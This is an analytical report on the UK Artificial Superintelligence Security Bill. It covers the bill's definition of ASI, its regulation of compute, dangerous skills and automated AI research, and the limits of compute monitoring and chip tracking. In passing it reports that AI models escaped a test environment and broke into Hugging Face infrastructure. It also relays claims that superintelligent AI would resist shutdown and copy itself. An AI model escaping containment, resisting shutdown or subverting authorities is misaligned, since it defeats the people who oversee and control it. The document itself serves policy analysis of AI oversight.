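# Powers to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligent AI: the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

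## The bill, its regulator and the idea of a precursor

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the United Kingdom. It would also give the Home Secretary powers to monitor and restrict the things that lead towards ASI. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted the bill. Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The government does not support it, and it will probably not become law.

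The bill addresses a problem of timing. Most product laws apply once a product exists, through inspections, damages and recalls. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that this approach cannot work for superintelligence. He writes that if developers build such a system with anything like present methods, nobody will control it, and it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. A regulator could do nothing by then, so the law has to act on the system's precursors.

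How far one accepts Sobel's argument depends on a disputed factual premise. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), spoke of "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but accepted that its possibility "must be taken seriously". Early action does not require Sobel's certainty, since even a modest chance of losing control for good would be a reason to act early. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the chance and the drawbacks of acting early.

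ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. A draft was online by May 2026, and ControlAI published the bill on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The wording changed slightly in between. Clause 3 of the May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has "capabilities" where *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes "capability" from the bill as introduced. That change is trivial, but there may be more significant ones. Clause numbers and quotations below follow the May draft.

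### What counts as an ASI system

Clause 1 gives the bill three purposes: to prevent the development of ASI systems in the United Kingdom, to monitor and restrict their precursors, and to secure progress towards an international agreement that does both. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections would qualify. This broad definition does little harm by itself, because the prohibitions use narrower terms.

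The most important of these is in clause 3. An ASI system is an AI system that could do "serious damage" to the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they carry out their work.

This definition depends on what a system could do to the British state, not on the system's size, design or test scores. The advantage is that a developer cannot escape the definition by switching to a new architecture, and a court does not have to decide what intelligence is.

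However, no inspector can observe the defining property in advance. The only conclusive proof that a system can render the police ineffective is that it has done so, and by then it has also defeated the authority the inspector works for. Before that, the inspector has to infer the property from more limited evidence. This is harder because the property depends on the system's circumstances as well as its software. A model with internet access, money and a thousand running copies can do things that the same model cannot do on an isolated machine. If the government improved its own defences, a system could also stop meeting the definition without changing.

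It is also uncertain how capable a system must be to fall within clause 3. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 models belonging to the AI company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If the target had been a British police force's network, a prosecutor could have argued that the models had circumvented a relevant authority. The case would then have depended on whether the models could do "serious" damage to national security. Few people would call those models superintelligent, but the wording of clause 3 does not require a system to be cleverer than human beings in general.

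An American bill with the same aim addresses this problem with a numerical threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An inspector could not reliably tell in advance that a system would meet this definition either. But the House version also pauses "advanced" AI, which it generally defines as a system trained using at least 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Officials can estimate that figure from records of the chips used and the hours they ran. The UK bill sets no such threshold and relies instead on precursors, leaving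 most of the detail about them to the Home Secretary.

### Three kinds of precursor

A precursor is something that is not itself an ASI system but that the law regulates because it leads towards one. Clauses 4 to 6 define three kinds. Under each definition, an item counts as a precursor only once the Home Secretary has specified it in regulations, which are detailed rules that a minister makes under an Act. The draft requires the Home Secretary to specify certain items but sets no deadline, although it allows only six months for the rules on self-reporting and whistle-blowing.

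A **precursor resource** is an input that developers need for a process that contributes materially to building an ASI system. It must be measurable "by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". Compute is the only resource that the Home Secretary must specify. Clause 4 defines it as the capacity to perform calculations on chips, devices or systems "designed or configured primarily for the purpose of accelerating artificial intelligence workloads". The definition has no lower limit, so it covers a single AI chip as well as a data centre with a hundred thousand. The Home Secretary takes scale into account later, when deciding which suppliers to supervise. The Home Secretary may also specify other resources, and electricity and training data both seem to fit the definition.

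A **precursor skill** is a capability of an AI system in which greater proficiency "is reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". Clause 5 requires the Home Secretary to specify four such skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons.

The word "indicative" implies that a skill is a sign of approaching superintelligence, whereas compute is a cause. Development stops if a regulator takes away an essential input, but if the regulator takes away only a sign, development may continue and become harder to follow. For example, a developer who removes hacking material from the training data will probably get a model that is worse at hacking but may be no further from superintelligence. The draft only partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to manage related capabilities from which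 a skill could transfer.

A **precursor accelerant** is a "technological or scientific objective" whose achievement would be reasonably expected to make the development of ASI systems significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must specify automated AI research as one. This is the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent and with material autonomy. Material autonomy means roughly that the systems shape the work without a person approving each major stage beforehand. Because the accelerant is the objective itself, a team that tries to automate its research and fails has still pursued it.

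A hypothetical laboratory that trains a model to write software would meet all three. It rents 10,000 AI chips from a cloud company for sixty days, which comes to 14.4 million chip-hours. An official can get that figure from an invoice without knowing anything about the model. The figure shows how much computing the laboratory did but very little about what it was for, since a model for predicting protein structures could use as many chip-hours.

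When training ends, the laboratory has a model that is good at finding faults in programs. A model that finds faults in order to repair them may also be able to exploit them to break into other people's systems. The invoice does not show whether it can, so somebody has to test the model with suitable tools and enough attempts. A poor test can miss the ability. A few days of further training on the right examples might also improve the skill, using too little compute to stand out in any supplier's records.

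The laboratory then uses the model to help develop its successor. The model is a programming tool if engineers ask it to correct a function and check the result, but the laboratory may be pursuing an accelerant if they ask it to propose training methods, run the experiments and choose what to try next. The chips and the model's test results could be the same in both cases. The cases differ in what people are trying to achieve and how much of the work they have delegated to the model, so an inspector would need project plans, instructions to the model, logs of its work and records of who approved what.

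The bill is least strict about compute, stricter about skills and strictest about accelerants. Suppliers of compute must keep records and report. Developers must take precautions against gains in a skill, and commit an offence if they fail to do so without reasonable excuse. Intentionally pursuing an accelerant is itself an offence. Clause 7 also ties skills and accelerants to the main prohibition, by counting work designed to produce a material improvement in a skill, or work that falls within an accelerant, as facilitating the development of an ASI system. Using compute does not count as facilitation.

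The easier a precursor is to observe, the more lightly the bill controls it. Compute is the easiest of the three to observe and has the lightest controls, while the accelerant, which an official must infer from evidence of purpose, is banned outright. This is because compute has countless innocent uses, whereas ControlAI sees automated AI research as a direct route to the danger. As a result, the heaviest penalties depend on the facts most open to dispute.

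### The precedent in explosives law

British law already controls some precursors. In 2015, Parliament extended the Poisons Act 1972 to cover explosives precursors, which are chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be made into bombs. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, bleaches hair, but strong solutions of it are used in homemade explosives. Members of the public need a Home Office licence to obtain a solution above 12% by weight, and the seller must check the licence before supplying it. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions and significant losses and thefts, including for some substances that need no licence.

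The reasoning is close to ControlAI's. Police cannot wait until someone has made a bomb, and they cannot monitor every home where one could be made, so the law places duties at the point of sale, where there are fewer people to supervise and a physical product is handed over. Compute suits that approach fairly well because a limited number of large suppliers provide it to identifiable customers in amounts that both sides measure. Clause 12 of the bill likewise obliges suppliers to report when they know or suspect that a customer is using compute for an offence.

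Even for compute, the comparison with the Poisons Act is incomplete. The Act can stop a sale, because a buyer without a licence may not have the chemical. The bill has no licence for compute, so the sale goes ahead and the supplier records it. The Act also applies mainly to private individuals and exempts trade buyers from needing a licence, whereas the bill mainly concerns large companies conducting their ordinary business. A concentration limit separates household peroxide from the dangerous kind quite clearly, but an AI chip cannot be made harmless by dilution. Unlike a chemical, a chip can also be reused for something else.

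A deeper difference is that explosives precursors can be identified from evidence. Chemists know which substances make which explosives, and investigators have studied the remains of real bombs, so an official who adds a chemical to the list can cite a known recipe. Nobody has built an ASI system, so the Home Secretary would have to choose precursors by forecasting how one might be built. If the forecast left out an important route, no smaller accident would reveal the mistake in time.

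The comparison helps little with skills and accelerants. A skill arises during a training run, sometimes without anyone intending it, rather than through a sale. The accelerant offence looks more like the offence of preparing terrorist acts in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which also covers conduct long before any harm. But the section 5 offence requires an intention to commit terrorism or to help someone else commit it, while the bill's accelerant offence requires only that a person intentionally engage in the activity. A researcher who automates AI research in the hope of curing a disease, and who opposes superintelligence, could still commit it.

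### The Home Secretary and the power to make rules

British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", which covers any minister of that rank. Clause 36 narrows this to the Home Secretary, whose department deals with policing, counter-terrorism and the domestic intelligence service. The draft gives no powers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which answered the Lords' question about superintelligence in 2025. ControlAI thus treats superintelligence as a matter of security rather than technology policy.

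The draft bill would give these powers to the Home Secretary, but much of the knowledge needed to use them is in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has the government's expertise in testing advanced models. The draft does not mention AISI. Clause 31 would let the Home Secretary designate a public authority, which could be AISI or a new body, to carry out enforcement, such as inspections and orders to stop work. The Home Secretary would remain responsible for what that authority did, and would still choose the precursors and write the rules for developers.

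Those rules would take the form of regulations, and Parliament's control over them depends on the procedure used. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must vote to approve regulations before they can take lasting effect. Under the negative procedure, regulations become law unless either House votes to annul them, normally within forty days. Members ordinarily cannot amend the text under either procedure. Annulment is very rare, and the House of Commons went more than forty years after 1979 without using it.

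Clause 39 makes the negative procedure the default. The affirmative procedure applies when the Home Secretary adds a new skill, and the drafters evidently meant it to apply to new accelerants too. But in the May draft, the relevant line of clause 6 mistakenly refers to itself instead of the power it should govern. A court might well correct such an obvious error, but on a literal reading new accelerants would fall under the negative procedure, even though each one would create a new serious crime.

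The draft deliberately puts other choices through the negative procedure. The Home Secretary could use it to add a new resource, and also to set the precautions that every AI developer must follow or face prosecution. As a check on the precautions, the Home Secretary must first lay before Parliament an assessment of the threats and the reasons for each measure, but members would not have to vote on it.

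### Where the bill stands

Sobel had been pressing for legislation for some time. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he reminded his party that its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and complained that more than a year had passed without a bill. The Lords took up the subject the following month. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records that Lord Hunt urged the government to take a lead and cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries did the same.

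The bill reached the Commons as a ten minute rule motion, which UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for 8 September under the title "Artificial superintelligence". This procedure lets a backbench MP, one without a government post, speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. One opponent may reply at similar length. If the House agrees, the MP introduces the bill, which then waits for second reading, the first debate on its principles. After that, it needs detailed scrutiny in committee, further stages in the Commons, the agreement of the Lords and royal assent.

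Sobel told the House that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", Pinsent Masons report. But a good speech does little to help a bill become law. Backbenchers' bills share a small number of Fridays in each session, and those whose sponsors won a place in the annual ballot go first. When time runs out, a single MP's objection is enough to stop a bill that the House has not debated. Ministers can give a bill more time, but they seldom do so for one they oppose.

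The government opposed the bill on the day it was introduced, telling MLex that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was "exploring" targeted action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a global agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported for The Next Web that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

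The government also turned down a narrower power, which would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres as a last resort. Members of the Lords had proposed it in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that the United Kingdom cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The same objection is relevant to a national ban on development. Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome that his bill may not by itself deliver an international agreement, but the draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek one.

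The Commons set the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November 2026, but this does not guarantee a debate. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judges the bill unlikely to progress much further without government support. The article does not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its programme for a new session, before late 2027. A private member's bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the session.

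By the end of November the government's language had moved closer to Sobel's, though its policy had not. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He cited a letter in which AISI wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this remained highly uncertain (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI also thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

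Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and called for international agreement on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street says they concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. None of them is a prohibition. Burnham also called AI that builds itself without human control a dangerous tipping point, which is very nearly the same as the accelerant in clause 6. He wants governments to agree on standards for it and has asked the companies to be transparent, whereas the bill would make attempting to create it a crime.

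## Compute: who supplies it, who uses it and what the records would show

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a large AI model, and these are expensive physical objects that take up space and draw electricity. This makes compute easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it for almost nothing, but nobody can copy a chip that way, and an hour of chip time used for one job is not available for another.

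Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the standard version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They write that large AI projects are detectable because they need big data centres and a great deal of electricity. An owner can keep people away from a chip much more easily than from an idea, and computing power is easy to measure and report. A few companies also dominate several stages of making AI chips, including design, fabrication and the supply of the lithography machines that print the circuits.

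That concentration helps a British regulator less than an American one, because the dominant companies are American, Taiwanese and Dutch. The number of firms grows further along the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors of AI chips, but these sell mainly through many smaller resellers around the world. Starting with the data centres where the chips end up is simpler. Most of these belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing, or to developers large enough to own their chips. Cloud companies already keep detailed records because they bill by use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research confirming that these records cover the core indicators a regulator would need.

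### What clause 12 requires

Clause 12 of the bill puts the duties on suppliers. The Home Secretary may designate any "resource provider", which means a person who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available compute in the United Kingdom. That covers a cloud company, a university that lends its machines to a start-up and probably a distributor of chips. The Home Secretary must give priority to providers with a significant share of the national supply, and must send each one a notice with reasons. The word "may" means the Home Secretary does not have to designate anyone.

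A designated company becomes a regulated resource provider and goes on a public register, which the Home Secretary must review at least once a year. Adding a company imposes a burden on it but requires only the notice, while removing one requires the approval of both Houses under the affirmative procedure. This is probably meant to stop a minister from quietly removing a company that has lobbied to be taken off. It also means that a firm that had sold its last data centre would stay on the register until both Houses approved its removal.

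Clause 12 requires each regulated provider to keep a register of its customers and show it to the Home Secretary on request. The register must record who each customer is, how much compute it received and what it wants the compute for, "so far as is known to the provider". A provider can therefore leave the purpose blank if it has never asked, or enter something as general as "software development" if it has. The clause does not require providers to verify customers' identities, and it does not specify a unit for the amount of compute or how long entries must be kept.

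Besides the register, the provider must send the Home Secretary periodic returns. A return gives the provider's total capacity, each large customer's share of it and any material change since the last return. A customer counts as large if its share exceeds a proportion that the Home Secretary sets in regulations.

Because the Bill defines a large customer by its share of a supplier's capacity, the returns would reveal least about the customers of the biggest suppliers, which the Home Secretary must designate first. If the Home Secretary set the proportion at 5%, a developer renting 4,000 chips from a company with 50,000 would have 8% of its capacity and appear in the return. If the same developer rented 4,000 chips from a company with 200,000, it would have 2% and not appear. The Home Secretary could set a very low proportion or ask for the full customer register, but clause 12 gives no power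 to set the cut-off as a number of chips.

Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any customer whom it "knows or suspects" of using compute for an offence. In money-laundering cases, English courts have held that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility of it. If courts read the bill the same way, providers would have to report on fairly weak evidence, which could produce many needless reports.

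A provider that pays no attention will suspect nothing and have nothing to report. Banks cannot use this as an excuse, because the money-laundering rules also apply when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under American export-control guidance, exporters should similarly not "self-blind" and should make inquiries when a sale shows warning signs. Clause 12 instead requires the Home Secretary to publish guidance on indicators of suspicion, which would help conscientious providers but would not oblige careless ones to look for those indicators.

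### From chips to operations

Suppose a developer rents 4,000 chips from a British data centre, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the developer gets only about 40% of that speed, a figure engineers call utilisation. Together the chips perform 4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. At the same rate, the developer reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 72 days.

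The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. The UK bill has no such threshold, but the calculation shows how much an official could work out from clause 12's records.

| Figure | Value in the example | Would the records contain it? |
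|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | 4,000 | Probably, as the "amount", though a provider could use another unit |
| Length of rental | 30 days | Only if the provider records dates or chip-hours |
| Full speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Not required, but published if the official knows the type of chip |
| Utilisation | 40% | No |
| Total operations | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No, but an official could estimate it |
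| Operations spent on training one model | Unknown | No |

If an official knew the chips and dates but not the utilisation, and had to allow for anything between 20% and 50%, they could say only that the developer would reach 10²⁵ operations in 58 to 145 days. The chip's speed is also uncertain, because many chips work about twice as fast if the developer stores numbers less precisely. With a legal threshold, errors of this size would determine whether a company had broken the law.

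Errors about utilisation matter much less if the official only wants to know whom to question. A start-up with 40 of the same chips would need almost twenty years to reach 10²⁵ operations, and no plausible error would make it look like the developer that has 4,000. The records would therefore be a good way to find large users but weak evidence of what those users had done.

An earlier ControlAI plan set fixed thresholds. It would have required a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and another for cloud companies and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations a second. About a hundred of the chips in the example would exceed that capacity, although at 40% utilisation they would take nearly eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Licensed providers would also have had to track their hardware and check their customers, neither of which clause 12 requires.

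### Cases the records would handle badly

A customer with 4,000 chips may be training a new model or running a finished one for chatbot users, and the chip-hours could be identical. The purpose column might help if the customer has been frank. Technical signs such as power use might also help, because large training runs tend to draw high power steadily for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so an official would need further evidence. The distinction between training and everyday use has also become less clear. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models after their initial training. In this process, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and much of the computing goes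 into the attempts, which look a lot like everyday use.

It is also unclear whether ordinary chatbot users count as customers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question uses the company's chips, so on a literal reading the company has made compute available to that person. The register would then list millions of members of the public, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. ControlAI presumably did not intend this, and a court might avoid it by holding that only people who control the computing themselves receive compute. The bill needs to make clear which reading applies.

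Developers often rent from several cloud companies at once, for ordinary reasons such as price and availability, so each company sees only its own part of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that software which tries to recognise training from patterns of use becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. The Home Secretary can see more than any single provider, because she has the power to ask for all the registers and add up the entries, but the totals will be right only if each customer's name matches across registers. Two providers might list different subsidiaries of the same group, and the draft does not require them to record company numbers or parent companies. On the draft's wording, the Home Secretary may prescribe the form of the returns but not that of the customer registers.

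The bill may leave a larger gap for developers that own their chips. Its definition of a provider includes anyone who "controls" compute, so the Home Secretary could designate such a developer. But if the developer used all its chips itself, its customer register would be empty, because it would be supplying compute to nobody else. Its returns would give its total capacity and perhaps nothing more. A group that held its chips in one company and employed its researchers in another would have an entry to make, but only because of its corporate structure. The simplest fix would be to treat a provider's own use as a customer's.

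The Home Secretary also has to know that such a developer exists, because clause 12 does not require owners of compute to identify themselves. Large buildings with large electricity supplies are hard to overlook, and another bill would give the government more information about data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee the cyber security of data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner's needs. With current servers, the 4,000 chips in the example would need roughly 5 megawatts, so Ofcom would oversee a commercial data centre that housed them, but not one that the developer ran solely for itself.

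The records may not cover chips in other countries. Clause 12 applies to people who provide compute "in the United Kingdom", and it is unclear whether that includes a Norwegian data centre renting chips to a team in London. For the offences, clause 38 treats an activity as taking place in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. The London team could therefore commit an offence using Norwegian chips that appear on no British register.

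A national law cannot fully solve this. A comparison of nine areas of AI policy, published by the research institute LawAI, finds strong benefits in overseeing compute providers internationally. Until an international agreement exists, British officials would depend on foreign providers or governments to share what they know.

### Checking who the customer is

Customer records are of little use if the names in them are false. Banks must verify who their clients are to help prevent money laundering, a practice known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim proposed the same checks for cloud companies in 2023, arguing that access to large amounts of compute is a chokepoint much like access to the financial system, according to the summary in *Beyond Training* (2026). Under their scheme, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours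 and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to see the customer's data or code. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a warning at half of it, the developer in the example would trigger the warning after about 36 days, if the assumed utilisation was right.

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024, and *Beyond Training* lists the four roles they give compute providers: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Under the bill, providers would mainly keep records, though they would also have to report suspicions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers go further by logging all use against verified identities and refusing large amounts of compute to unverified customers. Clause 12 of the bill lets a provider serve an unverified customer as long as it records the name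 it was given.

British law is stricter about some chemicals. Businesses can buy explosives precursors without a licence, but *The Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* forbid a supplier to sell to a business until the supplier has obtained certain details, including the business's name and address and the name of an authorised individual. A similar rule could apply to compute. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues urged the government to require compute providers to check their customers, and AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold.

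In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, and the department does not appear to have finalised the rule. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, still treat the regulation of cloud access under American export rules as a future possibility.

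Identity checks would probably do less for the UK bill than for export controls. An exporter worries about a buyer who conceals a link to a forbidden company, and a good check may uncover the link. The companies most likely to approach superintelligence are already well known and would pass any identity check. A British official would need to learn what they are doing. Avellar and Grunewald rate customer checks as moderately effective for enforcing export controls, but they give a low rating to the check most relevant to this, which compares a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. An AI company that gave its purpose as "training AI models" would pass.

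Customer checks are more practical for those who train models than for those who use finished ones. *Beyond Training* points out that customers who train models are usually large and identifiable, and commit to long jobs. Users of finished models send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically. A provider can reasonably investigate a few hundred customers who want thousands of chips each, but not everyone who sends a request.

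### Checking where the chips are

A register can list a company's 50,000 chips without showing whether they are still in its building. The bill does not require tracking and relies on inspections to find discrepancies. American lawmakers have given the problem more attention because they want to stop AI chip smuggling to China, and their proposals show what tracking could add.

The most promising technique for locating a chip measures how long it takes to reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip uses a built-in secret key to prove its identity in the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in a hundredth of a second. If the reply arrives a hundredth of a second after the message was sent, the signal has travelled at most that distance there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres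 away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area down. This method gives the chip's approximate location but does not show what work it is doing.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost less than $1 million and that a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chip-makers' profits. Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is developing its own. The method works only while a chip is running and connected to a network, so it would miss chips in transit or in storage. A capable adversary could also distort the timings or interfere with the servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using the method as a first alarm, followed by video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

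Physical inspections can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included dummy servers staged for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check whether equipment works. They also propose asking owners at random to send in particular chips within a day or two. They argue that this would cause little disruption because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One study of 1,056 chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

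The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so his account is only modest evidence that tracking is feasible, and weaker than Nvidia's public work on the technology.

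The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not require companies to fit location tracking or a remote off switch, and it accepts some existing security practices. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners might know when to expect them. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

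The act was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had become much more likely to pass. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The committee's version, as worded, applies to covered chips exported to any foreign country, including Britain. American officials might therefore know more about the location of chips in British data centres than the Home Secretary would learn from clause 12. An agreement to share that information could be cheaper than a British tracking system. The information would still not help with the bill's main concern, since a chip may be where it should be while its owner uses it for something the bill prohibits.

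### Whether compute still indicates capability

Critics of compute rules argue that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. If they are right, a regulator could have perfect compute records and still misjudge what models can do. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by LawAI, describes how rules fail when they target something easy to measure instead of what the lawmaker cares about. In 1992 the US Congress regulated digital music recorders on the assumption that people would use digital tape, and excluded recordings on computer hard drives. Music players that copied files from computers then fell outside the law. The article says compute thresholds may have the same problem.

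Better methods are one reason to expect this. Sastry and colleagues favour regulating compute but accept that progress in algorithms and hardware may make this less effective. They cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which greatly improved what developers could get from a given amount of compute. Suppose that improvements halve the compute needed for a particular level of ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take an eighth as many, and the 4,000 chips in the example would train it in nine days instead of 72. Research by AI systems, which the bill treats as an accelerant, could speed up such improvements.

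Developers can also make a model more capable after they have trained it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses gains from letting a finished model do more computing on each problem. A threshold for training compute would miss these gains. Cloud companies might notice unusually heavy use, but it is uncertain whether dangerous use would stand out from everything else customers do. Some specialised models are also dangerous without needing much compute, and Sastry and colleagues themselves doubt that compute rules can deal with these.

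The best reply is that the leading developers benefit from better methods too. A discovery that lets a small company match last year's best model usually lets a large company build a better one. Sastry and colleagues note that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. If that continues, the first developer to approach superintelligence will probably be among the largest users of compute, even if others could later follow with far less. A regulator would therefore still do well to look at those users first. The reply is weaker if the decisive advance is a new method that needs little compute, which nobody can rule out.

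The objection is also stronger against fixed thresholds than against clause 12. Over time, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations misses more dangerous models and, as chips get cheaper, catches more ordinary ones. Clause 12 covers any use of compute, including the extra computing a finished model does on a hard problem. The returns rely on shares of a provider's capacity, which do not go out of date as chips get faster. Clause 12 can avoid a fixed number of operations because it requires only information. A rule that banned or licensed large training runs would need a definite threshold, which officials would have to keep changing.

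Neither point resolves the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Beyond Training* reports Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make controls on a few cloud companies partly obsolete. Someone else has already done the expensive training, perhaps abroad, so British suppliers' records may show almost nothing about a person who adapts the model.

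## Skills: measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities

Because compute records do not show what a model can do, the bill also regulates skills directly. Clause 5 defines the four precursor skills, and clause 13 covers the precautions developers must take against improving them. Officials can apply these clauses only if they can measure the skills.

### The four skills and the word "independently"

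Clause 5 defines cyberattack capability as the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems and networks. Financial resource acquisition is the ability to obtain, control or direct money, credit or a business, on a scale "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". High-risk technology development covers designing, producing, modifying or procuring technology that poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security. The draft names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

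The definition of human manipulation is narrower and covers only systems that can persuade or deceive people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public. Expressing an opinion protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not count as such an action. The definition therefore includes persuading a diabetic to stop taking insulin but not persuading someone to adopt a political view.

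A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill independently. A system acts independently when human involvement is nominal, is limited to "providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system", or is otherwise too slight to be meaningful control over the material steps.

Clause 5 depends on what a system is capable of, not on how someone uses it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network. He chooses the target, asks the model to list weak points, picks one, asks for code to exploit it, runs the code and decides what to try next. The model is not acting independently, because he directs every material step. But it still has the skill if it could have done the whole job from a single instruction. A developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by keeping a person in charge of each step.

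Under the definition, a model that could not have done the task alone lacks the skill, even if its help made an incompetent criminal dangerous. The definition therefore excludes what researchers call uplift, the help that a system gives to a person. This fits ControlAI's aim of preventing superintelligence rather than computer crime. But a model will often help people with a task before it can do the task alone, so the definition excludes an early warning sign.

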